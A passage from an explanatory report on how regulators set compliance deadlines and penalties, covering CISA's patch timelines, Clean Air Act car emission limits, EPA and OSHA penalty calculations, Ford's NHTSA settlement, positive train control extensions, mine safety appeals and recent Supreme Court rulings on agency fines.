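- Is the flaw on CISA's list of exploited flaws?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

The answers produce sixteen combinations. *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* (Netzer, 2026) reproduces them in full. They follow a fairly simple pattern if total control counts as a "yes" to the last question.

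| "Yes" answers | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Three or four | 3 days |
| Two | 14 days, but 60 if the system is not exposed and the flaw is not on the list |
| One | 14 days if the flaw is on the list; 60 if the system is exposed or the attack can run automatically; otherwise the next major upgrade |
| None | The next major upgrade |

For three of the five combinations with a three-day limit, the agency must also check whether an attacker has already got in, because an update does not remove an intruder.

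This is still a system of fixed limits, but it uses some of aviation regulators' reasoning. The limits also change with the circumstances. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* points out that an agency can get more time by taking a system off the internet. If a listed flaw gives attackers total control but can't be exploited automatically, the limit would go from 3 days to 14. This gives an agency that can't install an update quickly a good reason to reduce the danger in another way first.

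Feasibility also influenced the limits. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told Federal News Network that CISA chose three days over 24 hours because it thought agencies could meet the longer limit. CISA analysed the flaws at one agency and found that 1% needed a fix within three days, while more than 60% could wait for the next system update. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, welcomed the clearer rules but doubted that more than a hundred agencies could keep to a three-day limit.

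Repair data give some support to these doubts. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median repair took 43 days. CISA quoted these figures from the telecoms company Verizon, according to CyberScoop. They are not limited to federal agencies, most of the organisations had no legal deadline, and the number of flaws was rising fast, but the median repair still took far longer than a three-day deadline would allow.

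SecurityWeek reported from CISA's figures that the number of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies, which had deadlines, and by 31% at local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, which did not. The comparison suggests that a binding deadline helps even without a fine. However, federal agencies also had CISA's reporting system and may have started with a larger backlog, which could explain some of the difference.

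CISA's other evidence is harder to interpret. CISA says that organisations fix listed flaws 3.5 times faster than other flaws, while an earlier figure was that listed flaws took nine fewer days on average. Both figures can describe the same repairs only if the average listed flaw took less than four days to fix. The list also contains the flaws that attackers are using, which a competent security team would hurry to fix even without a due date. The figures show that people act on the list, but not how much of the effect comes from the deadline and how much from the warning.

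Very short limits also have a drawback, because they leave little time for testing. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) warns organisations not to install updates on important systems before testing them. It cites an outage that hit about 80% of Microsoft 365 customers in November 2026. The cause was a bug in a July update, which appeared only under heavier use than Microsoft had tested. The article also supports sorting flaws by risk. Microsoft reported 1,093 flaws in a month, and attackers were already exploiting one of them. An organisation that tried to fix all of them in three days would have no time to test the updates.

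CISA began using the new limit before the general start date. On 26 October it listed two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and set a due date of 29 October, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*. A few days earlier, the security company CrowdStrike had looked for successful attacks and found only probing and failed attempts. CISA had to choose between acting on incomplete evidence and waiting for proof that someone had broken in.

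Agencies must follow the full timetable from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, will require cloud providers to adopt matching rules on the same day. It will revoke the certification of providers that have not adopted them by the end of a grace period on 7 March 2027. Losing federal customers could cost a provider more than many fines would. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* reports that CISA will reassess the limits every fiscal year, so it should be able to correct the three-day limit if agencies can't meet it.

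### Dates set before a solution exists

All of these deadlines work best when someone already knows how to do the repair. The law firm Wiley Rein called CISA's timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), and pointed out that the guidance does not cover flaws for which no update is available. In those cases, an agency can still disconnect the affected system.

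The 1970 amendments to the US Clean Air Act required new cars to emit about 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides a year later. No carmaker had a production car that could meet these limits. Congress had based them on the air quality it thought public health required, not on what engineers said they could build. A company that sold cars above the limits could owe up to $10,000 for each one, which was more than most new cars cost.

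The argument for such a date is that a firm has little reason to look for a solution if not having one excuses it from acting. Congress had grounds to be suspicious of the large US carmakers, because the Department of Justice had sued them in 1969, alleging that they had conspired to hold back the development of pollution controls. The companies had settled.

The deadline brought a new technology into use. Most new American cars in the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, which turn much of the pollution in exhaust into less harmful gases. But carmakers did not meet the original limits on time, and the government postponed the limits more than once. The hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980, the carbon monoxide limit in 1981 and the original nitrogen oxide limit only in 1994.

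Part of the trouble was the size of the penalty, which could have stopped production at a large carmaker and put huge numbers of people out of work if enforced. In 1973, a federal appeals court sent back the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to delay the 1975 limits, partly because it thought the economic risk of being wrong about the technology outweighed the harm from a year's delay. A carmaker could reasonably guess that the government would postpone the deadline rather than close a factory.

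It also helped that the solution was fairly close. Engineers had worked on exhaust catalysts since the 1950s, and regulators could measure in a laboratory whether a car met the limit. Carmakers still could not have succeeded alone, because lead ruins catalytic converters and the government had to make fuel companies sell unleaded petrol. The experience is good evidence that a deadline can push a half-developed technology into production, but much weaker evidence that one would work for a hazard with no promising approach or no agreed test of success.

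For those hazards, a regulator can set a deadline for showing that the product is safe instead of a deadline for fixing it. NHTSA did this when it told Takata to show that its remaining inflators were safe or face a recall. This deadline could protect drivers even if Takata never discovered why the inflators exploded, because carmakers could replace them with a different design. If no substitute exists, the regulator can only take the product out of use, and users lose its benefits until someone finds a solution.

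## How the size of a penalty is calculated

A missed deadline can cost a firm a few thousand dollars or many millions. The statutory maximum is the highest penalty the law allows for one violation, one day or one series of violations. Regulators usually charge much less. They follow written policies to set the amount based on how serious the violation was and how the firm behaved. Some regulators also calculate how much money the firm saved by breaking the rule.

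### What the law allows

OSHA can propose a penalty of up to $16,550 for a serious violation in a US workplace, and up to $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. An employer that has not fixed a hazard by the date in its citation can face a penalty of up to $16,550 a day. *2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update* (Gilmore, 2026), a memo to the agency's regional heads, lists these amounts.

With limits this low, the size of a penalty depends heavily on how OSHA counts violations. If an employer knowingly leaves the guards off ten machines, OSHA can treat this as a single violation, with a maximum penalty of $165,514. In cases it considers egregious, it can penalise the employer for each machine separately, which raises the maximum to about $1.66 million. Under OSHA's manual, local officials need approval from the top of the agency to do this.

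Setting the penalty per item works less well for mass-produced goods, so US vehicle law caps the total for a related series of violations. At $7,000 a car, the penalty for GM's late report on its ignition switch reached the $35 million cap after 5,000 cars, and the other 2.2 million cars did not increase it. Congress tripled both the per-car amount and the cap in December 2015, so a carmaker still reaches the cap after 5,000 cars.

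Some laws set the maximum penalty as a share of a firm's turnover, meaning its total sales. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious violations, and the EU's AI law also ties its maximums to turnover. This keeps the maximum large enough to matter to a very big company, but turnover is a poor guide to what a company can afford. A 4% penalty would take more than a year's profit from a supermarket chain with a 3% margin, but less than a seventh of a year's profit from a software company with a 30% margin.

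### How the EPA builds up a penalty

In *A Framework for Statute-Specific Approaches to Penalty Assessments* (1984), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tells staff to calculate the firm's economic benefit from the violation, add an amount for the violation's seriousness, and then adjust the result. The agency confirmed in *Calculation of the Economic Benefit of Noncompliance* (2005) that a penalty should at least recover the benefit. Otherwise, a firm that broke the rule would be better off than a competitor that paid to comply on time.

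The benefit can come from three sources. A firm that installs equipment late has the use of the money in the meantime. It may also avoid some costs permanently, such as the wages of people who would have run the equipment. Finally, it may profit from illegal sales, such as sales of a banned product, in which case EPA staff estimate that profit. The profit can be much larger than the savings. A firm that sells a product before finishing a required safety test may save little on the test but earn a great deal from the early sales, as might an AI developer that released a model too soon.

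The gravity amount is harder to defend because nobody can observe the right penalty for a violation. EPA's framework describes choosing one as "an essentially subjective process". To make the results consistent, staff rank violations by their actual and possible harm, how long they lasted and how important the rule is to the regulatory scheme. For example, a missing label is a serious violation if the label is people's only protection from a dangerous chemical, but a visible warning sign that is slightly too small is not serious.

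Staff then adjust the gravity amount for the firm's conduct. They can make the following changes on their own authority, and can make larger ones if they justify them.

| Reason | Change to the gravity amount |
|---|---|
| How deliberate or careless the violation was | Up or down by as much as 20% |
| Whether the firm promptly reported it | Up or down by as much as 10% |
| Correcting the problem before litigation | Down by as much as 50%, or 25% if the firm will not settle |
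| A similar earlier violation | Up by as much as 35%, or 70% after further repeats |

A firm gets a reduced penalty for reporting its own violation only if the law did not already require the report. Takata and GM could not have earned this reduction by reporting their defects. Staff must never reduce a penalty because a firm did not know about a rule, since this would reward firms for not learning the rules.

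EPA generally does not ask for more than a firm can pay, but the firm has to prove that it can't pay more. Staff first consider payment over time or some public service in place of money, and reduce the penalty only as a last resort. They can still seek a penalty that would close the company, for instance if it refuses to correct a serious violation. EPA is concerned that a failing business could otherwise finance itself by polluting. EPA's approach is harsher than the one the judge and the states took with Takata.

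EPA usually proposes the resulting figure as the penalty in its own administrative cases. In court, the government asks for the statutory maximum in its complaint, and staff normally keep their lower target private during negotiations. They may settle for less than the firm's benefit from the violation in a few situations, such as when the benefit is below about $10,000, when the agency would probably not recover it at trial, or when the full amount would bankrupt a firm that the public needs.

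The framework is old, but EPA was still using its main considerations in January 2025, when it listed them in a rule adjusting penalties for inflation, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *EPA Final Rule*.

### What a two-year delay is worth

Consider a factory that has to install $20 million of equipment by a certain date and does so two years late. If the firm can earn 8% a year on its money, then on the original date it needed to set aside only

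20 ÷ 1.08² = $17.15 million

to have $20 million two years later. The delay saved it the difference, about $2.85 million before tax and inflation.

Taxes and rising prices usually make the saving from delay smaller. A firm can deduct the cost of equipment from its taxable profit, but if it buys late, it gets the deduction late. If the price of the equipment rises by 3% a year, the firm eventually pays $21.2 million for it, and the saving falls to about $1.8 million.

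The size of the penalty also depends on when the firm pays it. The delay was worth $2.85 million to the firm as of the original deadline. By the time the firm installs the equipment, that saving has grown at 8% a year to about $3.33 million. A penalty of $2.85 million paid then would leave the firm almost half a million dollars ahead of a competitor that had bought the equipment on time.

EPA's framework has a shortcut for quick estimates, which is to take 5% of the delayed cost for each year. For this factory, that gives

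0.05 × $20 million × 2 = $2 million,

well below the full figure. The framework allows the shortcut for deciding whether to pursue a case and for opening negotiations, but generally not where a hearing on the amount is likely. The shortcut also leaves out avoided costs. If the equipment costs $500,000 a year to run, the firm has saved up to another $1 million that it will never have to spend.

Leaving the running costs aside, suppose that staff set the gravity amount at $1 million. The firm has one similar violation on its record, which adds 35%. It corrected the problem before litigation but will not agree to a penalty, so the reduction is 25%. These adjustments raise the gravity amount to $1.1 million, and the penalty comes to about $4.43 million.

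The firm's history and cooperation changed the total by only $100,000, because those adjustments do not normally apply to the benefit. A firm therefore can't keep its savings by cooperating. It also doesn't gain from drawing out negotiations while the equipment is still missing. After a third year the benefit would be about $5.2 million, and under the framework staff should raise their target accordingly.

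The method is weakest in relying on staff to know what the fix would have cost and what the firm earns on its money, because the firm knows more about both. Even a perfect calculation would only take back the saving from firms that get caught, so the gravity amount has to provide the rest of the deterrence.

### From gravity to a workplace penalty

When OSHA sets a penalty, the law requires it to consider the gravity of the violation, the size of the business, the employer's good faith and its history of violations. OSHA does not calculate how much the employer saved by not fixing the hazard, so an employer that avoids a $500,000 repair and one that avoids a $500 repair can start from the same penalty.

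OSHA's inspectors judge gravity by asking how bad the most serious injury they could reasonably predict would be, and whether it is relatively likely or unlikely. High severity means death, permanent disability or chronic, irreversible illness. Medium severity means an injury or temporary illness that puts someone in hospital, and low severity means one that needs only minor treatment. Gilmore gives the starting amounts for serious violations:

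| Severity | Injury more likely | Injury less likely |
|---|---|---|
| High | $16,550 | $11,823 |
| Medium | $14,187 | $9,457 |
| Low | $11,823 | $7,093 |

The starting penalty for a hazard that could kill someone is only 40% higher than for one that would probably cause a minor injury. The reductions applied afterwards affect the final amount much more.

For example, a workshop with 20 employees might have an unguarded machine that is likely to put someone in hospital. The workshop has a good written safety programme, OSHA found no serious violations there three years ago, and the owner fits a permanent guard while the inspector is still on site. OSHA reduces the penalty for each of these three facts and for the workshop's small size. It applies each reduction to what is left after the previous one, since adding them together would give 130%, more than the whole penalty. OSHA made two of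 the reductions more generous on 14 July 2025, so the same workshop would have paid more under the old rules.

| Step | Before July 2025 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | $14,187 | $14,187 |
| Size of business | 60% off: $5,675 | 70% off: $4,256 |
| Good faith | 25% off: $4,256 | 25% off: $3,192 |
| History | 10% off: $3,830 | 20% off: $2,554 |
| Quick fix | 15% off: $3,256 | 15% off: $2,171 |

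The revision cut the workshop's penalty by a third because it extended the largest reduction for employer size from employers with up to 10 workers to those with up to 25, and doubled the reduction for a clean history. The new rules also applied to open cases in which OSHA had not yet issued a penalty, according to ASSP, a professional body for safety specialists.

OSHA argues that lower penalties make it easier for small firms to spend money on removing hazards, according to the compliance company 3E. The quick-fix reduction fits this argument, because an employer has to make a permanent repair to get it, normally at once or within 5 days and never later than 15. The size reduction does not require the employer to fix anything quickly. The history reduction is even odder, because an employer that OSHA has never inspected can also get the 20%, and OSHA cannot tell from that employer's record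 whether its workplace has been safe or dangerous.

States that run their own workplace safety programmes do not have to adopt the new rules. OSHA's *Are state plans required to adopt similar guidelines?* explains that state programmes must be at least as effective as the federal one, and the agency concluded that the new rules did not make enforcement stricter.

The most dangerous violations get fewer reductions. If a violation is likely to cause an injury of high severity, OSHA gives no reduction for good faith or a quick fix. The workshop would still get the reductions for size and history, so its penalty for a hazard likely to kill a worker would be $3,972. Local officials can refuse the reductions, for example after a death or when an employer has failed to report a serious injury, but they have to explain why.

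OSHA can also add 20% if the employer has had a high-gravity citation in the past five years. But the total can't exceed the statutory maximum, and the penalty for a high-gravity violation already starts at that maximum. A large employer gets no size reduction, so its penalty for a second high-gravity violation of a different kind is no higher than for the first.

OSHA multiplies the starting amount when an employer repeats the same kind of violation. For an employer with more than 250 workers, the multiplier is 5 for the first repeat and 10 for the second, so a second machine hazard like the workshop's would cost $70,935 and a third $141,870. For smaller employers, the multipliers are usually 2 and 5.

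The average penalty for a serious violation is $4,678 in federal cases and $2,720 in states with their own programmes, according to Barab (2026), a former deputy head of OSHA. Barab doubts that penalties between $4,000 and $20,000 have much effect on medium-sized or large companies. A large employer probably worries more about a repeat violation than about the first penalty.

### Each day after the deadline

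A daily penalty grows for as long as a violation continues. OSHA can propose one when the citation is final, the deadline has passed, and an inspector returns and finds the same hazard. OSHA counts the days from the day after the deadline to the day before the new inspection. The only reduction it applies is for the employer's size.

If the workshop had promised a guard and never fitted it, it would owe at least $4,256 a day. An inspector who came back 46 days after the deadline would find 45 days of violation, but OSHA normally limits the total to 30 times the daily amount. The workshop would owe about $127,700, nearly 60 times its original penalty after all the reductions. For a large employer at the top of the scale, the 30-day limit would be $496,500.

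The daily penalty gives an employer a strong reason to fix a hazard in the first month, but it normally stops growing after 30 days. Under the EPA method, the penalty keeps growing with the benefit of delay. Local officials can ask to exceed the 30-day limit through the procedure for egregious cases. They can also reduce the penalty by 60% for an employer that has fixed three of five similar hazards, and an employer that reasonably believed it had finished the work may owe nothing.

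### Why US maximums did not rise in 2026

Congress set OSHA's maximum penalty for a serious violation at $1,000 when the agency began, and raised it to $7,000 in 1990. The maximum then stayed the same for 25 years, while inflation cut its value by nearly half. A 2015 law raised it to $12,471 in 2016 and required agencies across the federal government to increase their civil penalties every January in line with consumer prices.

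The law ties each increase to the consumer price index for the previous October. The government shut down in October and November 2025, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not produce October's figure. On 17 April 2026 the White House budget office cancelled the year's increase and told agencies to keep their 2025 amounts. Its director argued in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (Vought, 2026) that the law provides no other way to calculate the increase, and that using one would invite disruptive lawsuits. The Department of Labor announced in the Federal Register that it would comply, and promised a thorough review of its penalties in 2027.

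Barab criticized the decision and suggested that the government could have used the September or November index or estimated the missing October index. The budget office has a reasonable legal point, because the law names October and an employer facing a higher penalty could have objected to a substitute. But the office issued its memo four months after the law's deadline for guidance, and it could have used that time to ask Congress for a one-line correction.

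At 3% inflation, the increase would have added about $500 to the maximum for a serious violation. That is much less than the one-third cut the workshop received in July 2025, but the freeze applies to every federal agency and to employers of every size. Its effect could also become permanent, since each increase builds on the last one. The missing October figure is also the starting point for calculating the January 2027 increase, because the formula compares each October with the one before.

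Penalties can still rise when the statutory maximum is frozen. EPA (2022) explained that it updates the amounts in its penalty policies by choice and separately from the statutory maximums. OSHA's starting amounts, however, move with its maximum, so the freeze affects even its smallest penalties.

### Ford's $165 million

A settlement can divide a penalty into parts that cost the firm very different amounts. In November 2024 Ford agreed to a $165 million civil penalty, the second-largest in NHTSA's history after Takata's, for recalling cars with faulty rearview cameras too late and giving the agency incomplete information. NHTSA asked Ford about complaints in July 2020, and a month later Ford gave the agency data showing high failure rates in several 2020 models, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *NHTSA Fines Ford $165M, Orders Overhaul of its Process for Issuing Recalls*. Ford then issued a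 recall, and about a year later the agency began investigating whether it had done so soon enough. Ford settled but disputed the findings.

NHTSA announced a $165 million penalty against Ford without explaining how it had arrived at the total. Under the consent order, Ford had to pay $65 million upfront and must spend another $45 million on meeting its obligations under the order. The remaining $55 million is deferred until the agency determines that Ford has met those obligations, according to Insurance Journal's *Ford Hit With Near-Record $165 Million Penalty on Recall Failure* (2024). Only 39% of the $165 million was therefore certain to reach the government.

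The required work includes a system for analysing safety data, a laboratory for examining low-voltage electronics and a way to trace parts to individual cars. Ford must also review every recall of the previous three years and file new ones where necessary. An independent monitor oversees the work for three years, and NHTSA can extend the order for a fourth year.

Required spending appeals to a safety regulator because better data might help find the next faulty camera, and a payment to the Treasury would not. But Ford keeps the laboratory and the software, and a careful carmaker might have bought them anyway. EPA does not let a firm offset its penalty with a project that it could reasonably be expected to undertake as sound business practice, and most of the environmental benefit has to go to the public. Ford's $45 million in required spending would have trouble meeting those conditions.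 It is better understood as the cost of repairing Ford's recall process than as a punishment for the late recall.

Ford issued more than 150 recalls in 2025, nearly double the previous one-year record for a carmaker, according to Fox Business' *Ford in deep water after sweeping recalls hit every model since 2020*. GM had set that record, 77, in 2014, the year NHTSA penalised it over the ignition switch. Ford attributed its increase to a strategy of finding and fixing problems quickly, and said it had more than doubled its team of safety and technical experts in two years. The order probably also contributed, since it made Ford re-examine its old recalls. Carmakers may issue more recalls after a penalty because they have become quicker to admit defects or because their cars have more defects, and it's impossible to tell which from the count alone.

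## What happens when the deadline passes

A deadline can pass without the firm fixing the hazard or paying anything. The firm may get more time, or it may appeal and owe nothing until the appeal is over. Even if it loses, it may be able to withhold payment until the government sues. Regulators can avoid some of this delay by stopping the dangerous activity or by getting the firm to agree to penalties in advance. The agency may also miss its own deadline, which may leave firms with no obligation to meet.

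### Fifty years to automatic train control

Positive train control automatically brakes a train if the driver is about to pass a stop signal, take a curve too fast or run through a switch left in the wrong position. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents but can't make rules, took up the idea after two commuter trains collided at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, killing four people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, the board's first recommendation, in 1970, was only that the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) study whether some form of automatic control was feasible. Federal regulators had already ordered 49 railways to install simpler devices on some lines in 1922.

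The FRA resisted a general requirement for decades because of the cost. In 2009, when it had to write the rules, it estimated that the equipment would cost more than $10 billion to install and $850 million a year to maintain, and would prevent about $90 million a year in accident losses. The system doesn't protect trespassers or drivers at level crossings, who make up most of the people killed on US railways.

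Congress required positive train control after two fatal accidents. In 2005 a freight train in South Carolina ran through a misplaced switch, hit a parked train and released chlorine gas, which killed nine people. The House and Senate then passed separate bills. According to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) report *Status of Positive Train Control Implementation* (2015), the House version would have allowed two-year extensions, and the Senate's narrower version set a 2018 deadline. On 12 September 2008, while the two houses were still negotiating, a commuter train driver in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles missed a red signal while texting, and the resulting collision killed 25 people. Thirty-four days later the president signed a law that required train control by 31 December 2015 and gave the FRA no power to extend the deadline.

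GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015), a report by Congress's auditors, found that 20 of the 29 railways they interviewed expected to finish one to five years after the 2015 deadline. The railways blamed a shortage of radio frequencies, a small number of suppliers and late software. They also run trains on each other's tracks, so their systems had to work together, and one large freight railway had to decide what to do about 260 other operators. According to Progressive Railroading, the head of the freight railways' trade association said the railways had always considered the deadline unrealistic.

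These difficulties were real, but some railways dealt with them faster than others. By July 2015 Metrolink, the commuter railway in the Chatsworth crash, had fully equipped all 109 of its locomotives. BNSF, a freight company, had finished 2,389 of its 6,000, and Union Pacific had started on most of its 6,532 but finished none.

The government was also partly responsible for the delay. The FRA issued its main rule in January 2010, then spent more than four years revising which lines it covered, partly because the trade association sued. It asked Congress for train control funding every year from 2011, and by 2015 Congress had granted part of one request. GAO also found that the railways' annual reports lacked the detail the FRA needed to monitor the companies. The agency set up a task force to collect better data in May 2015, seven months before the deadline.

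### Why Congress moved the date

The FRA threatened to penalise railways that missed the deadline, and it could have charged them for every day they were late. In October 2015 Union Pacific told customers that, without an extension, it would refuse shipments of chemicals that are toxic to inhale from 30 November and suspend passenger trains by the end of December (Butler, 2015, *Union Pacific Update on Positive Train Control*). These two kinds of traffic triggered the duty to install train control, so the company could have avoided the penalties by giving them up, but chemical plants and commuters would have suffered as well.

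President Obama signed an extension three days after the notice. Congress had removed the FRA's power to grant more time, presumably to prevent railways from persuading the agency to do so. The railways therefore appealed to Congress instead, where the threat of a national disruption was much more persuasive than it would have been in a regulator's review of one company's schedule.

The new deadline was the end of 2018, but the FRA had to grant up to two more years to any railway that had installed all its hardware, acquired its radio frequencies and met conditions on training and testing. In December 2015 Congress also barred the FRA from requiring plans for completion by 2018, according to the agency's chief counsel in *Oversight of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States* (Reyes, 2018). *Rail industry says key safety technology not due until 2020* (Lowy, 2018) reported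 that by February 2018 industry groups were describing the end of that year as the date for qualifying for an extension.

Two fatal crashes happened in places where railways were still installing the system. On 18 December 2017 an Amtrak passenger train left the track near DuPont, Washington, on a curve where the speed limit dropped from 79 to 30 miles per hour, and three passengers died. Seven weeks later another Amtrak train, at Cayce, South Carolina, ran through a switch left open to a siding and hit a parked freight train, killing two crew members. The signals there were out of service for work that included preparing for train control.

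In 2015, Congress tried to protect passengers during the wait by requiring passenger railways to list every curve, bridge or tunnel where the speed limit fell by more than 20 miles per hour, and to plan how they would warn drivers and enforce the limit. According to NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019), the DuPont curve was not listed because the line had not yet been upgraded when the railways submitted their plans. The FRA could have asked for updates but did not. Amtrak planned to introduce extra verbal warnings between crew members at the curve in January 2018, several weeks after passenger service began.

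Business Insurance's *Train crash drives regulation* reports that the board's chairman told Congress train control could have prevented 22 accidents that had killed 23 people since the 2008 law. The extension can't account for all of those deaths, because 12 of the victims died in derailments in the Bronx in 2013 and Philadelphia in 2015, before the original deadline. The five people killed at DuPont and Cayce died after that deadline.

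On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the FRA announced that train control was operating on all 57,536 miles of route that required it, as Transport Topics reported. The conditions attached to the second extension probably helped, because regulators could check for missing hardware well before the final date. Railways also had to set yearly targets and could be penalised for missing them. In 2017 the FRA issued its first penalty notices under the programme, seven for missed hardware targets and seven for late progress reports. By the following February, twelve of the fourteen cases had ended in payment or an agreement to pay. But Union Pacific had already spent $2.3 billion of an expected $2.9 billion by the end of 2016, so it had good reason to finish even without the threat of a penalty.

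Congress gave the railways seven years to install train control, but they took twelve. Nearly four decades of recommendations before 2008 had not produced a national system. The NTSB investigated 154 accidents between 1969 and 2019 that train control could have prevented, and Safety+Health put the deaths at 305. Congress moved the deadline twice, and a large part of the industry treated each date as negotiable until the last one, but the deadline still achieved more than the recommendations had.

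### Appeals that suspend the repair

A firm that can't get an extension may be able to gain time by appealing. In most US workplaces, contesting an OSHA citation suspends the duty to fix the hazard. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) regulates mines under a stricter law. A mine operator must fix the hazard by the inspector's date even if it contests the citation. If the hazard remains after that date and the inspector sees no reason to allow more time, the inspector orders everyone out of the affected area except the people needed for the repair.

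If an employer has to rebuild a ventilation system during its appeal and then wins, it can't recover the money. But suspending the repair until the appeal ends can leave workers with permanent injuries from a hazard that should have been fixed. It also gives employers a reason to contest citations they expect to lose, because even a losing appeal postpones the expense. For hazards that can kill, the mine rule seems clearly better, at least if an operator with a strong case can get a quick hearing.

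British workplace law uses both approaches. An inspector can issue an improvement notice, which gives the employer time to correct a breach, and an appeal suspends the notice. If the inspector thinks an activity carries a risk of serious injury, they can issue a prohibition notice, which can stop the activity at once. An appeal suspends that notice only if a tribunal decides it should. The effect of an appeal therefore depends on the danger, whereas in the United States it depends on whether the hazard is in a factory or a mine.

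### Contested penalties before Upper Big Branch

Mine operators must still repair a hazard while they appeal, but they don't have to pay the penalty until the appeal is decided. This became important after 2006, when Congress and MSHA sharply raised mine penalties in response to a series of fatal accidents. Operators began to contest far more penalties, and by early 2010 about 16,000 cases were pending at the commission that hears mine appeals, several times as many as a few years earlier.

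The delay also hindered MSHA's use of a power meant for operators that fixed each hazard when told to and then let it return. Once MSHA found a pattern of serious violations at a mine, it would respond to each new serious violation by ordering miners out of the area until the operator had fixed the problem. This would continue until the mine passed a complete inspection with no serious violations. But MSHA's policy was to count only violations that were no longer under appeal, so an operator could postpone the finding by contesting its citations. In more than thirty years, the agency had never fully used the power against any mine.

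Upper Big Branch, a coal mine in West Virginia owned by Massey Energy, received 515 citations and orders in 2009. MSHA proposed about $1.1 million in penalties for these and for violations in early 2010. Massey was contesting most of that amount when the mine exploded on 5 April 2010, killing 29 miners.

The evidence that the backlog was to blame for the disaster is mixed. MSHA admitted afterwards that a computer error had kept Upper Big Branch off its list of mines with a potential pattern of violations in late 2009. Without the error, the mine would have received a warning despite its appeals. Inspectors had also ordered miners out of parts of the mine 48 times that year. Each order ended when the company dealt with the specific hazard, but the same kinds of hazard came back. The backlog weakened the penalties, but the more serious failure was that MSHA treated a persistently dangerous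 mine as a series of separate problems.

In 2013 MSHA changed its rules so that it could count violations still under appeal. This removed a reason to contest them, but it also let the agency act on citations that a judge might later throw out.

Some mine operators didn't pay their penalties even after their appeals ended. In 2014 NPR and the newsletter Mine Safety and Health News reported that mine owners owed nearly $70 million in overdue penalties, and that mines with unpaid penalties had higher injury rates than other mines. Most operators paid, but those that didn't could usually keep mining, because MSHA could close part of a mine over hazards but not over unpaid penalties.

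### When the government needs a jury

Two recent Supreme Court rulings have changed how some US agencies can collect penalties. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury in the kinds of lawsuits that courts of law traditionally heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the court decided that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, could not use its own judges to penalise an investment manager for fraud. The court reasoned that civil penalties are a punishment, which courts of law traditionally imposed, and that the SEC's case closely resembled an ordinary fraud claim. The SEC could also take the penalty from a person's wages without a jury ever deciding whether that person had committed the fraud.

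The ruling put many other penalties in doubt. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that more than 200 statutes let agencies impose civil penalties in a similar way. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit*, by a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief supporting the government in the second case, describes how some lower courts extended the ruling to tobacco regulation and labour disputes, while many others refused to go that far.

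The second case concerned the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect data on their customers' locations. Both companies paid and then appealed, arguing that they should have had a jury. They lost by eight votes to one in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026) because the court held that a company receiving such an order has no legal duty to pay it, which makes the FCC's orders look rather weak.

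If the company refuses to pay, the FCC can only refer the case to the Department of Justice, which has five years to sue and may decide not to. At trial, the government must prove its case again, and the company can dispute both the facts and the FCC's reading of the law before a jury. In the meantime, the penalty earns no interest, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid order against the company in its other proceedings. The FCC can order a payment without a jury because the order isn't binding.

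An agency may need a jury trial before anyone has to pay its penalty, depending on the kind of violation and how the agency collects.

| Penalty | Position after the two rulings |
|---|---|
| SEC penalties for fraud | The SEC has to sue in a federal court, where the accused can have a jury |
| FCC penalties of the kind AT&T received | Nobody has to pay until the Department of Justice wins a new trial, with a jury if the company wants one |
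| Federal penalties for hydropower violations, and some penalties at the Department of Energy, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Department of Health and Human Services | The government already has to sue and prove its case afresh if the firm won't pay, so these are probably valid |
| OSHA penalties | A 1977 Supreme Court ruling allows them without a jury, and *Jarkesy* did not overturn it |

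The examples in the third row come from the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). The fourth row relies on an exception for "public rights", which are certain disputes between the government and private parties that Congress can assign to an agency. The court has never fully defined this exception. In 2026 it agreed to hear *Sun Valley Orchards*, a case about penalties for employers of temporary foreign farm workers, and its decision may settle how far the exception reaches.

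A firm facing a penalty like the FCC's now has more reason to delay paying. If it can earn 8% a year on its money, a $10 million penalty paid five years late without interest costs it the equivalent of $6.8 million today. It might also win at trial or never face one. The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may refuse to pay, which would leave more enforcement to the Department of Justice, which has its own budget and priorities. Congress could avoid this by letting agencies bring such cases themselves.

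The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* takes a more cautious view of how much has changed. Many companies will probably still settle, because the FCC can still put them through a long investigation and publish detailed findings against them, and a trial brings its own costs and publicity. But a company facing a large penalty and a weak case against it is now in a much better bargaining position, and safety regulators that rely on the same procedure should expect this to affect them too.

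### Stop orders and agreed penalties

A regulator that wants to avoid an argument over money can issue a stop order, which halts an activity or takes a product out of use until someone deals with the hazard. Nobody has to set an amount, because the firm loses income every day the order is in force, and the loss ends as soon as the work is done. The order also protects people until then, which a penalty doesn't.

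Not every regulator can order work to stop. An MSHA inspector can order miners out of a mine immediately, but OSHA has to ask a federal court to halt work that puts employees in imminent danger. In the meantime, the OSHA inspector can only urge the employer to act.

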